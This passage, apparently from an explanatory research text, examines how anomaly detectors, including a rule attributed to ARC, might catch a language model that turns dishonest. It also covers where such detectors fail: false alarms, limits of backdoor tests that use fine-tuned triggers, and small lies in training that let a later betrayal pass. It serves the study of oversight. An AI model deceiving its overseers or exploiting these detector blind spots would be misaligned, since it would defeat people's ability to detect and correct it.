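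But requiring this much detail brings back false alarms. Many harmless beliefs, such as the current year, also stay constant across the trusted set. A detector built to prefer small circuits would treat both the year and the decision to be honest as constants, and flag an input when either changes and affects the answer. Some researchers doubt that any level of detail would catch every betrayal without flagging many harmless changes.

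In functional attribution, the model's weights determine the level of detail. If the model computes whether to answer honestly for every input, the weights used in that computation also affect its losses on trusted inputs. A dishonest answer could then correlate strongly with honest ones, and the flat-direction argument would not apply. The backdoor tests can't show whether this happens, because fine-tuning gave the tested models a special response to a trigger.

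The model might also have lied in small, unnoticed ways during training, in which case lying is not new at any level of detail. ARC's rule can still work if such lies explain less than ε of the trusted behaviour. If they explain 2% and ε is 1%, every qualifying set must include lying as a legitimate cause, and the rule will pass a later betrayal that works the same way.
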